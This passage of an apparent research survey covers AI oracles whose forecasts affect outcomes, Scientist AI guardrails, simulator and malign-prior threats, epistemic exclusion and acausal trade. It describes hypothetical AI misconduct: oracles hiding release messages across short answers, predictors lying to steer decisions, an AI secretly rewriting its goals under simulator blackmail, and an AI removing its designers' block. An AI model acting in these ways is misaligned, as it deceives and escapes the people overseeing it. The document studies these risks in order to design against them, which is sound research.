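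The design therefore works best for questions where the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. "Which of these shares will rise most?" is a bad question if investors will buy whichever share the oracle names. The design also allows questions that an automatic system couldn't score. For example, to find out which research project is most promising, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

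Short answers can still combine into a dangerous message. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so specifying one takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't score either half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both oracles released. A single oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could also spread such a message across its answers, so this design also requires the oracle to be myopic, meaning that it cares only about its reward for the current question.

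### Scoring forecasts that change outcomes

An organisation that needs to use every forecast may prefer to publish them all and change the scoring rule. The theory of scoring rules mostly assumes that forecasts have no effects. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). When forecasts do have effects, ordinary rules reward a forecaster for making the world more predictable, as the Brier score did when a forecast could make a bank run 95% likely.

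For yes-or-no questions, designers can reduce this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that if the forecast has only a bounded influence, some scoring rules make the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes. A short calculation shows how this can work. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for proper scoring rules, which is to pay g(p) + (F − p) × g′(p). Here p is the forecast, F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and g is a strictly convex function that the designer chooses. If the chance of the event depends on the forecast as f(p), then a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

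f(p) − p = −f′(p) × g′(p)/g″(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. On the right, f′(p) measures how strongly the event responds to the forecast. The designer can't control this, but can choose g so that g′/g″ is small. With g(p) = e^(kp), this ratio is 1/k for every forecast, so a larger k means a smaller error.

In an earlier example, the chance of an event was 0.05 plus 0.9 times the forecast. The only fixed point was 0.5, but the Brier score led the oracle to announce 1. With the exponential rule and k = 90, the best forecast is 0.6, which gives the event a chance of 0.59. With k = 900, the best forecast is 0.51, which gives it a chance of 0.509.

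However, even with k = 90, an improvement in accuracy then counts about 10³⁹ times as much for forecasts near 1 as for forecasts near 0, which would make the rule very hard to use in training. The rule also gives an honest forecaster a higher expected score when the event is more likely. If there are several fixed points, the oracle will therefore favour the highest. A mirror-image rule would make it favour the lowest, so the designer's choice of rule can determine which way the oracle pushes. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule brings the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point.

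They also consider forecasters that aim for *performative stability*. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would score better under the probabilities it brought about. These forecasters report fixed points, but they have to ignore their own influence when they compare forecasts, and stability doesn't determine which fixed point they report. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) instead adds audits to the model. Ordinary proper scoring rules still reward manipulation in this model, but Chan constructs a simple class of rules that doesn't.

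### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which optimizing a forecast for accuracy leads to avoidable deaths. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast is a fixed point, since one above 70% lowers the chance to 20% and any other leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care. A forecast slightly above 70% would save most of these patients, but its expected Brier loss would be about 0.41 instead of 0.13.

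The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the better option. Each forecast then assumes a fixed treatment, so it can't affect its own accuracy by changing the treatment. But the predictor can still influence which option the hospital chooses. An honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.16 if the patient gets extra care and 0.09 if not, so the predictor does better if the hospital withholds the extra care. It can bring this about by claiming that extra care raises the chance of death to 95%. The hospital then never tries the extra care, so nobody scores the false forecast. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule solves this problem for a single predictor if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

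Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and reward each one with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. A choice that makes the outcome easier to predict helps every predictor equally, so none of them gains from it.

The main theorem assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities. The decision maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option she would have chosen if she had known the true probabilities.

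1. Either predictor can guarantee itself a payment of 0 by copying the other. Since the payments add up to zero, both expect exactly 0 in equilibrium.
2. Suppose a predictor exaggerates an option so much that it looks better than the best option really is. The decision maker takes an exaggerated option. The other predictor could give the true forecast for it without changing her choice, and would then expect more than 0. This contradicts step 1, so it can't be an equilibrium.
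3. Suppose instead that a predictor makes the best option look worse than it is. The other could report the truth about it. By step 2 nothing looks better, so the decision maker would take it, and the honest predictor would again expect more than 0.
4. So in equilibrium both predictors are honest about the best option, and she takes it.

Suppose both predictors in the hospital example claim that extra care leads to death 95% of the time. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care. The honest predictor then has an expected loss of 0.16, while the liar has an expected loss of about 0.72, so on average the honest predictor gains 0.56 and the liar loses the same amount.

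Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can give the incentive for honesty, so this incentive is unlikely to arise by accident. It is weaker for options that the decision maker doesn't take, but she can strengthen it by choosing at random among the options she finds acceptable, without risking a terrible one. A proposed alternative rewards one system for the results of the actions it recommends and another for accurate forecasts. But the first reward requires someone to write down how good each result is, which zero-sum scoring doesn't require.

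Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Training took account of how each forecast changed the decision, which directly encouraged manipulation. Without any remedy, the model became very accurate about the chosen actions because it steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results improved.

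A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Removing the reward for influencing decisions reduced the manipulation, but zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the same model reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that the small differences help because they give the more accurate version an incentive to have its forecast tested.

These results come from one small artificial environment, and the theorem doesn't cover predictors with different information. The method also requires the forecast to have its influence mostly through a decision maker's choice. For example, if a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecast can still influence what she orders there.

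Identical predictors could also lack an incentive to be honest if they reason acausally. An equilibrium holds the other predictors' reports fixed while one predictor considers changing its own. But two copies that follow EDT would each expect the other to give the same report, and so expect a payment of 0 whatever they said. Even a slight interest in the outcome could then lead them both to lie. Hudson's training method does hold the copy's forecast fixed, but this doesn't guarantee that a trained model will treat it as fixed when it reasons.

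### Scientist AI

Competition cancels the reward for influencing decisions. Developers could instead train a predictor without ever creating that reward. Training it on historical data may not be enough. Hudson notes that a model might still learn to search for high-scoring answers, or that developers might keep the models that perform best once deployed.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI as a safer path than the general-purpose agents that leading companies are building. The nonprofit LawZero released a mathematical framework for the design in July 2026 and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In the framework, Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that answers questions of the form "how likely is y, given x?". Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities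 that results from updating a starting set, called the prior, on a fixed body of data.

Before training, another system rewrites most texts as reports of what someone said. For instance, a claim that the Earth accelerates upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. The predictor has to explain why people say such things and estimate hidden facts, including whether each claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will keep the predictor from imitating the goals people express in their writing.

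Training must also be *consequence-invariant*. Informally, no part of it may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. Developers may add observed effects to the data for a new training run, but may not use them to adjust the current one.

The formal definition uses relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling, the chance that a training step turns one predictor into another equals the chance that it turns the relabelled version of the first into the relabelled version of the second. Training that rewarded a predictor for making heads more likely would fail this test, because it would favour that predictor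 over its relabelled version, which makes tails more likely.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counter that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore a fixed point, and a predictor could steer the counter without ever being wrong. To bring it to 10, the predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. A predictor unaffected by swapping up and down can't do this, because if it announces 3/4 at 5, it has to announce 1/4 at −5, which pushes the counter away from 10. It could still steer the counter towards 0, since swapping up and down leaves that behaviour unchanged, so the definition rules out only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process because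 a partly trained predictor will almost certainly lack it.

### The arguments for accuracy and safety

The accuracy argument is that only the posterior has zero loss, so training with enough computing power should bring the predictor close to it. The predictor should then very rarely give a confident answer where the posterior is uncertain. This assumes that one of the models available to the predictor describes the world correctly, and that more data help identify it. Training also has to succeed on the questions people ask, and the predictor has to represent a statement such as "the drug is safe" with the meaning people give it. Bengio and colleagues support the last assumption with informal arguments and suggest ways to test it. Even a perfect match with the posterior doesn't guarantee the truth, because the data may be poor or the prior mistaken.

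The safety argument concerns predictors that do not match the posterior. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the probability of the harm too much.

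Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require a predictor to make many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging the steps of a harmful plan to be safe. They argue that few of the predictors with any given loss make the combination of errors needed to cause such a harm. Since training doesn't reward the harm, it should have no particular tendency to produce those predictors.

Under their theorem, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R at every step of training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a trillion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

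The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could produce thousands of these errors.

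If the predictor is untrained, the outcome can depend heavily on the guardrail's exact rule. Suppose the predictor gives everything a probability of about 50%, and so predicts that no reply increases the risk. A guardrail that looks only for an increase would let through everything a harmful chatbot wrote, and R could be close to 1 for this chatbot. A guardrail that blocked any reply with a predicted risk above 1% would block every reply. This case matters because the theorem is meant to cover every stage of training, even though nobody would deploy an untrained predictor.

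Neither C nor R can be calculated directly for a real system. Testers could show that a claimed value is too low by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the value right. A simpler result doesn't require C to be small, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power. In that limit, a predictor that reaches the posterior is safe if using the posterior behind the guardrail would be safe.

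The argument also doesn't cover harm from misuse, harm from honest mistakes, or the safety of any agent that developers build around the predictor. Part of the network might pursue a goal that never appears in the network's explanations, a problem Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly addressed. They report no experiments and have not yet specified an algorithm for rewriting the data.

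### How Scientist AI handles forecasts that affect their own truth

A predictor with no stake in the outcome still needs a way to answer when its answer changes the outcome. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an outside intervention. For any possible forecast q, people can ask the predictor how likely an event would be if they published q. Each of these questions has a definite answer, and the effects of publication never feed back into training. In causal notation, a fixed point is a value that satisfies

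q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Here Q gives the predictor's probability and "do" marks the intervention. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, searches for such a value. If there are several, the scaffold chooses among them using human-written rules that people can inspect. It might choose the value with the lowest predicted harm, so in the earlier bank example it could publish the low forecast. If there is no fixed point, it can publish the forecast closest to its own result.

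This moves the choice between fixed points out of the predictor and into code that people can check, but someone still has to make the choice well. Hudson's hospital is a hard case because it has no fixed point. The forecast closest to its own result is 70%, which leaves the chance of death at 90%, a gap of 20 points. Any higher forecast leads to extra care and a gap of at least 50 points. A scaffold that only minimised the gap would therefore publish 70%, the same forecast a predictor rewarded for accuracy would choose. If the hospital gives no extra care when it has no forecast, the guardrail would allow this, since publishing 70% is no worse than publishing nothing.

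The scaffold could publish 71% to save the patient, but it would know that figure was false. It would do better to ask for the chance of death with and without extra care. A predictor that gains nothing from either choice has no reason to misreport these chances, so if its model is accurate, the hospital learns that they are 20% with extra care and 90% without it.

Treating publication as an intervention also avoids logical counterfactuals, much as Holtman's planning world does, because the published number is a separate variable that anyone could set. But this approach doesn't account for other copies of the same program. Suppose two newspapers use identical copies of the system, and a warning of a petrol shortage in either paper would be enough to cause one. Each copy predicts that the other paper will publish the warning, so it calculates that its own warning adds no harm. Both guardrails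 allow the warning, and the shortage follows. Withholding both warnings would have prevented the shortage, but neither guardrail compares publishing both with withholding both. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting predictors to future work.

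## Forbidding thought about distant superintelligences and simulators

A predictor with no stake in its answers may still think about any subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the blunter restriction that the first advanced AI systems should not think about distant superintelligences at all. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human, and a distant one, such as one that aliens built in another galaxy, is too far away to affect the Earth by ordinary means. The article *Modeling distant superintelligences* on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, lists four dangers of thinking about them.

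1. To predict what a hostile superintelligence would do, the AI may simulate it in great detail. The simulated mind could then find a way to take over the AI from inside.
2. The AI may come to believe that it is probably in a simulation, and that the true causes of everything it observes are whatever the simulator wants them to be.
3. The AI may give in to blackmail. For example, it might predict that a superintelligence that wants only paperclips will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.
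4. A model of an alien civilization could contain simulated people detailed enough to suffer, so the AI could harm them just by thinking about them. Yudkowsky calls this *mindcrime*.

His proposal assumes that no known task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences. A system can use chemistry to design batteries without a theory of aliens, so the ban should do little to limit its usefulness to developers. But a capable AI might come to the subject by itself, for instance by investigating why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. Designers would have to remove its reasons for pursuing such questions. The ban is unnecessary for a system that can't model a dangerous mind or reason about logical decision theories.

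### How simulators could redirect an AI's goals

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains the danger from simulators. Suppose an AI's goal is to do what the people typing its instructions really want. A distant superintelligence runs 999,999 simulated copies of the AI, each with a simulated person typing the same instructions. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, it will be almost certain that the simulator created the person at the keyboard. The simulator can decide what that person "really wants", and so what the AI tries to do.

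No signal passes between the superintelligence and the AI, so the superintelligence can influence the AI only through the AI's beliefs about it. An AI that never models distant superintelligences is therefore safe from this kind of influence. If the AI does model them, running the simulations could be worthwhile for the superintelligence. If they use a millionth of the resources it would gain by controlling the AI, they are worth running even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The superintelligence would save even those resources if the AI believed in simulations that nobody ran.

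The attack needs three conditions:

- The AI reasons about the causes of its observations in a way that includes the possibility of being simulated.
- It expects distant superintelligences to use logical decision theory and to want something from its part of the universe.
- Its goals refer to the causes of its observations, so a change in its beliefs about those causes can change what it tries to do.

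Making the AI follow CDT doesn't help, because an AI that thinks it may be simulated has a causal reason to please the simulator. But designers could weaken the third condition by adding a check that depends directly on what the AI senses, such as a stop signal. A distant mind can't make the AI doubt that the signal arrived, because the programmers can send it at any time.

A commenter on the article thinks people could limit the damage if the AI's beliefs about simulators led it to make only a few mistakes. But an AI that was 99.999% sure it was simulated could make tens of thousands. The commenter calls this a failure of learning, since an AI that has wrongly expected a hundred times to be in a simulation should learn that it isn't in one.

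This works against simulators who intervene often. If the AI expects them to intervene at half of its decisions, each decision without an intervention halves the odds that it is simulated. After 17 such decisions, odds of 99,999 to 1 fall below 1 to 1. But simulators who wait for a single important decision give the AI no such evidence before it. The reply to the commenter adds that the superintelligence might really be running a million copies. The AI's belief would then be reasonable, and a method that removes only false beliefs would not remove it.

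### Simulators inside a very general prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described another way for simulators to gain influence, through the *universal prior* (or Solomonoff prior), an idealised method of prediction. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program n bits long a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, regardless of its running time. A program 10 bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of its weight.

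Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Some very short programs describe whole universes. One might consist of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, together with a starting pattern and a rule for reading one cell as output. Xu estimates that a version able to produce intelligent life would take about 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
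2. If such a program runs long enough, intelligent beings may appear in its universe and gain control of much of it.
3. They work out that a short program generates their universe, so its output carries weight in the universal prior. Someone in another universe may be using that prior to make an important decision.
4. They guess which cells the program reads as output, and arrange those cells so that they correctly predict the other user's data. Programs that predict the data badly drop out, so theirs gains influence.
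5. When the important decision comes, they output a false prediction that leads the user to do what they want.

An honest program has to describe the user's universe and specify which camera, on which planet, the data come from. The simulated beings can avoid some of this description by choosing which universes and decisions to predict. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes they could try to predict, because only those use a version of the prior that favours the beings. They might also care about only one decision in a thousand. If they care about one universe in a billion and one decision in a thousand, they can concentrate their predictions by a factor of a trillion, which offsets about 40 extra bits of program length.

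Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, lists the argument's assumptions. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, because it takes extra bits to specify a very late moment. Its inhabitants must have enough computing power for the simulations and care a great deal about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. The target universe must be computable, and the predictor in it must be able to reason about the simulators. Wyeth thinks the argument has no obvious logical error, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't dangerous in practice.

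Michael Cohen, who debated CDT with Yudkowsky, doubts that the beings could carry out the fourth step. He thinks any attempt to control the output would be a guess, because nothing inside their universe shows them which events the program writes to its output. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano answers that they could use many channels at once and would only have to beat a camera on Earth. A rule that picks out that camera's data is also very complicated, and nobody placed the camera with the rule in mind. The disagreement is partly about which ways of reading a universe are simple, which neither of them can measure.

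*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the simulated beings can't strictly use it or simulate anyone else using it. A real AI would have to use an approximation, and the argument may or may not apply to the approximation.

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, argues that the problem extends well beyond the universal prior. In her example, wizards summon a being to save their world. It easily works out the laws of that world but can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid. One explanation is that someone built the world around its point of view, so the being starts to serve these supposed builders. Kosoy thinks any AI could make this mistake if it prefers simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations, and can work out which universes would be likely to simulate it. It is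 dangerous to rely on the AI being unable to work this out, because a more capable version may succeed.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* also does not rely on the universal prior. An agent about to make a pivotal decision notices that simulators have a motive to create many agents in the same position. A simulation containing only the agent's own observations would take very little compute, so simulators could run millions of them.

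If Christiano is right, stopping an AI from choosing to study aliens isn't enough, because programs that describe simulators are already among the explanations it uses to predict ordinary data. One could try to repair the prior, for example by penalising long-running programs, since simulators need time to evolve. Xu also considers using very precise historical data to choose the version of the prior, which would make the user's choice harder for simulators to predict. Yudkowsky's ban instead requires a way to keep certain explanations out of the AI's reasoning altogether.

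### Epistemic exclusion

In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) defines the term as a design limit that keeps an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allows only a restricted class of models of it. If the AI can rewrite itself, it must also have no preference for modelling the excluded part. At the time, nobody had investigated how to build a lasting limit of this kind.

He asks how an AI could predict everything in the world well except the contents of your basement. Suppose you grow plants there under electric lamps, and the AI has to predict your electricity bill. It notices that something uses 2 kilowatts for 12 hours a day, starts after you buy seeds and stops shortly before you sell vegetables. To forecast the bill, it may invent a variable with these properties. It has then modelled your basement under another name, and a filter for the word "basement" will miss it. An AI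 barred from thinking about simulators could similarly invent a variable for "whatever determines which events follow important decisions".

His other example is a brilliant mathematician who must never know whether 333 is a prime number, meaning one that only 1 and itself divide. Several ordinary calculations give the answer away:

- The digits of 333 add up to 9, so 9 divides it. The mathematician would have to avoid this familiar test whenever it saw the number written down.
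- Multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 gives 333.
- There are 67 primes up to 332 and also 67 up to 333. Anyone who knows both totals can work out that 333 is not one of them.

The designer therefore has to remove the fact and also block every way of reaching it, including methods the mathematician needs for other problems. If the mathematician refuses to multiply 3 by 111 but multiplies 3 by 112, it may notice the gap and think of 333.

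Yudkowsky points out that practical exclusions don't have to meet this standard, because partial ignorance may be enough to serve their purpose. If you can accept a somewhat worse forecast of your electricity bill, the AI has much less need to model the basement. Distant superintelligences should be even easier to leave out. Astronomers have observed no aliens, so, as Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* notes, excluding them shouldn't disturb the rest of the AI's model. The effects of people's ideas about aliens are harder to avoid. An AI that predicts what a novelist or an astronomer will write next may have to follow their thoughts about other civilizations.

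A commenter replying to Kosoy suggests using the AI's motives to enforce the exclusion. The AI would have a concept of rebuilding its whole picture of the world from arguments about which observer it is, and would be averse to doing so. If a task made such reasoning attractive in some other way, the AI would stop and ask a person. Kosoy had already objected to a similar suggestion, that the AI should stop whenever its motives conflict. If the AI stops at the smallest conflict, it will never get anything done, but if it tolerates small conflicts, it may still accept the hypothesis about simulators, which can seem so much more probable than the truth that the AI feels very little conflict.

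### The behaviorist genie

A *genie*, in Nick Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A *behaviorist genie* is allowed to model minds only with an approved class of models. For example, it might be allowed to use the rule that 95% of people leave a building when the fire alarm rings, but not to work out what any of them is thinking. This restriction covers humans, other AIs and some parts of the genie itself as well as distant superintelligences, so it also addresses mindcrime and manipulation of the programmers.

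A behaviorist genie could still be extremely good at physics and engineering, and Yudkowsky considers it one of the few restricted designs that might be both safer and powerful enough to matter. Unlike an LCDT agent, which can understand how people react and ignores this only when choosing an action, a behaviorist genie never acquires a detailed understanding of people.

He describes two ways to build one. In the first, the genie may be able to modify itself, but it detects when a modelling problem is becoming a problem about minds and switches to an approved model. It must do this even when modelling things that people only partly affect, such as traffic or the price of copper. To prevent mindcrime, the designers also need a *nonperson predicate*, a test that passes only computations that are certainly not people. The test must have no loopholes but still pass enough computations for the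 genie to do its work. The genie also needs a way to tell when it is starting to model a distant civilization, and all of these limits must survive its changes to itself.

The second route is an AI that doesn't improve itself, runs only on known algorithms, and has carefully limited abilities. People monitor the subjects it thinks about and must approve each new one. Never approving distant superintelligences as a subject may be nearly enough to keep the AI from thinking about them, as long as it can't get around the list of approved subjects by modelling them elsewhere.

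Approval could take a lot of work, though. Yudkowsky considers an AI that tries to set up a new model of people once a second. If each request takes a minute to check, the developers need 60 people on duty at all times, or 180 working eight-hour shifts.

A commenter on the article thinks developers would be very unlikely to give up so much ability for safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine a system that is safe until it starts thinking about people, and would take this as a sign of some deeper fault. The first objection is strong against the behaviorist genie, which could not learn in detail what its users value, but much weaker against a ban that covers only thinking about distant superintelligences. The second applies to both, since programmers should not trust a system that a single thought could turn against them.

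### Removing the motive

Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* proposes changing an AI's goal so that it gains nothing from dealing with distant agents, while leaving it free to think about them. In his example, an agent called Clippy wants paperclips and another called Stapley wants staples. They can't communicate or affect each other. Each can defect by making one of the item it wants, or cooperate by making ten of the item the other wants.

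The two agents are identical except for their locations and goals, and both know this. So they cooperate, as EDT and LDT agents do in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and each gets ten items instead of one.

Armstrong then supposes that Clippy is switched on only if some event X happens, such as a button working properly. X is almost certain, so it hardly affects the original calculation. If p is the number of paperclips, he replaces Clippy's goal with

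p′ = p − E(p | not X).

The term he subtracts is the number of paperclips Clippy would expect to exist if it had never been switched on. He changes Stapley's goal in the same way, using a separate event. The new goals reverse the comparison:

| What both agents do | Paperclips made | Paperclips made if Clippy had never been switched on | Clippy's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
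| Defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both cooperate, Stapley makes the ten paperclips whether or not Clippy exists, because it can't tell, so Clippy gets no credit for them. If both defect, the only paperclip is the one Clippy makes, and Clippy gets full credit. The same calculation applies to Stapley, so both agents defect.

A commenter worries that Clippy could cheat by taking over other producers and claiming their output. The formula prevents this in simple cases. If a factory would make 1,000 paperclips without Clippy, Clippy earns nothing by taking it over and making the same 1,000. Another worry is that an agent with this goal will stop caring about what happens after it is destroyed. Armstrong replies that X concerns whether anyone ever switches the agent on, so the agent still values its effects on the world after it is gone.

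The barrier fails if the other agent can check whether Clippy exists. Suppose Stapley makes paperclips only when Clippy has been switched on. Without Clippy, there would be no paperclips to subtract, so cooperation earns Clippy the full 10. If Clippy can check on Stapley in the same way, they cooperate again. Armstrong offers the method as a first idea and admits he is still confused about acausal trade.

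Another option might be to leave the AI's thoughts and goals alone and have it refuse to deal with simulators. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent could ignore simulators who would create it only if they expected it to obey, since simulators who can predict its refusal have no reason to create it. Another commenter replies that the agent might never see the situation this way. It may just come to believe that most of its available actions will end in disaster, and it has to use its beliefs to choose. The first commenter's formal version of the refusal also relies on a logical counterfactual that nobody has defined, so it brings back the problem these restrictions are meant to avoid.

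### Whether the danger deserves attention

Christiano, who described the problem with the universal prior, doubts that designers should worry about an AI simulating a hostile superintelligence. He thinks this would matter only if thinking about aliens were a much better way to build powerful AI than anything people were already doing, which would require AI development on Earth to be extremely slow. He also expects any system with so much computing power to think about its own thinking. It would then need to judge its own weaknesses accurately, and designers have to solve that problem anyway. He worries that researchers who raise strange and poorly supported concerns will make it harder for others to take real ones seriously.

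Yudkowsky replies that he means an AI that is already very powerful but whose goals make it use only a fraction of that power. A hostile mind inside it could be much smaller and still be dangerous, because nothing would limit its goals in the same way. This answers Christiano's first point, since the AI needn't gain any power from thinking about aliens, but it doesn't show that such a simulation is likely. Yudkowsky agrees that he wouldn't start with this problem with people who already find the subject hard to take seriously.

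Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems relevant to acausal trade, argues that the subject is much more ordinary than stories about simulators suggest. He thinks distant civilizations could reach agreements using fewer resources if they wrote proofs about each other instead of running simulations. One tool for this is Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement "both civilizations keep the agreement". The lemma applies if both adopt the rule of keeping the agreement when they can prove "if x has a proof, then x is true".

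1. If x is true, then "if x has a proof, then x is true" is also true.
2. So anyone with a proof of x can extend it to a proof of that conditional.
3. By their rule, a proof of the conditional leads both civilizations to keep the agreement. So if x has a proof, x is true.
4. They have now proved the conditional itself. The rule therefore applies, and both keep the agreement.

Neither civilization has to simulate the other simulating it. Critch also thinks it is more efficient to ask what many civilizations could agree on than to bargain with each one separately. He expects the answers to include familiar norms, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home or changing their beliefs. In his view, no powerful, dangerous idea about acausal trade holds up under clear and careful reasoning.

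Wei Dai, another writer on decision theory, replied that most of the participants might be misaligned AIs that other civilizations had built by accident, so it is hard to predict what they would agree on. Critch doubts that AI systems would automatically discover or obey these norms. His argument also applies best to careful reasoners, while Yudkowsky's proposal is meant for early systems whose reasoning nobody can yet trust. Such a system could do serious damage by making a mistake about simulators, even if a wiser one would have seen nothing to worry about.

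### Whether a capable AI would remove the block

A writer using the name Lorec accepts the danger but thinks an exclusion is the wrong defence. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI, slightly smarter than its creators, that wants to carry out a small task without harming humanity. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers try to identify a mysterious opponent who may be communicating from outside the Earth, and realises that its own creators may not be who they seem to be.

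The AI notices that something stops it whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its own values. The obvious explanation is that its creators put the block there to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence that had already gained control of the AI might have done the same thing while pretending to be humanity. Because the AI cares about the real humans, it feels obliged to rule this out, and it removes the block. The designers then have no control over how it learns to defend itself against distant minds.

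Lorec would prefer to give the AI good defences from the start, so that it has no reason to undo its designers' work, but admits to having no idea how. Lorec also concedes that a single imagined case doesn't prove much.

The story assumes that the block works only partly. To suspect that a distant superintelligence installed it, the AI has to think about distant superintelligences, which the block should prevent. A complete block would stop the suspicion from forming, but the basement and the number 333 suggest that one is very hard to build. The AI could also notice a gap in its reasoning without knowing which subject is blocked, as someone might notice a page missing from a diary. It might then investigate because it wants its reasoning to be reliable.

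The designers could tell the AI about the block and explain why they installed it. This would remove some of the mystery, but a hostile simulator would give the same explanation, and the explanation itself would mention the forbidden subject. Lorec's argument is weaker against an AI that can't modify itself and whose designers approve each subject it models. Such an AI might have the same suspicion but have no way to act on it.

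## Whether the restrictions hold as capability grows

The AI in Lorec's story starts with a working restriction and removes it. Developers of today's systems can have trouble getting a restriction to work in the first place, because they don't write the rule a neural network uses to choose its answers. Training adjusts the network until it scores well, and quite different rules can produce the same scores.

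### Many rules fit the same training record

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, apply this point to an oracle that learns to forecast from historical data. They call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They consider consequence-blindness ideal for safety and equivalent to following LCDT, but argue that developers can't count on getting it.

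1. The outcomes in the historical data came about without the oracle. The data contain no case in which its forecast affected the thing it forecast.
2. Many rules for choosing a forecast therefore earn the same score in training. One rule is to report an honest estimate. Another is to announce whatever will score best after people have reacted to it.
3. The score gives training no reason to favour one of these rules over the other. Something else decides which one the network learns, such as how simple each is to represent.
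4. Once people read the forecasts and act on them, the rules can recommend different answers.
5. So even a perfect record on past questions doesn't tell developers which rule the oracle follows.

Some of the rules that fit the training record would lead an oracle to seek opposite outcomes. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer gains from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error gains if people stop asking. Neither can influence the supply of questions during training, so both answer as accurately as they can.

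Rules can also differ in when a forecast's accuracy is judged. Suppose an oracle forecasts that a factory will miss a delivery, and the manager later asks it how to schedule the work. If its goal is only to make forecasts that are good at the time, it has no reason to give bad advice, but if its goal is to have been right in hindsight, it gains by recommending a schedule that makes the factory late. Both kinds of oracle would look the same in training on historical data, because neither could influence an outcome after forecasting it.

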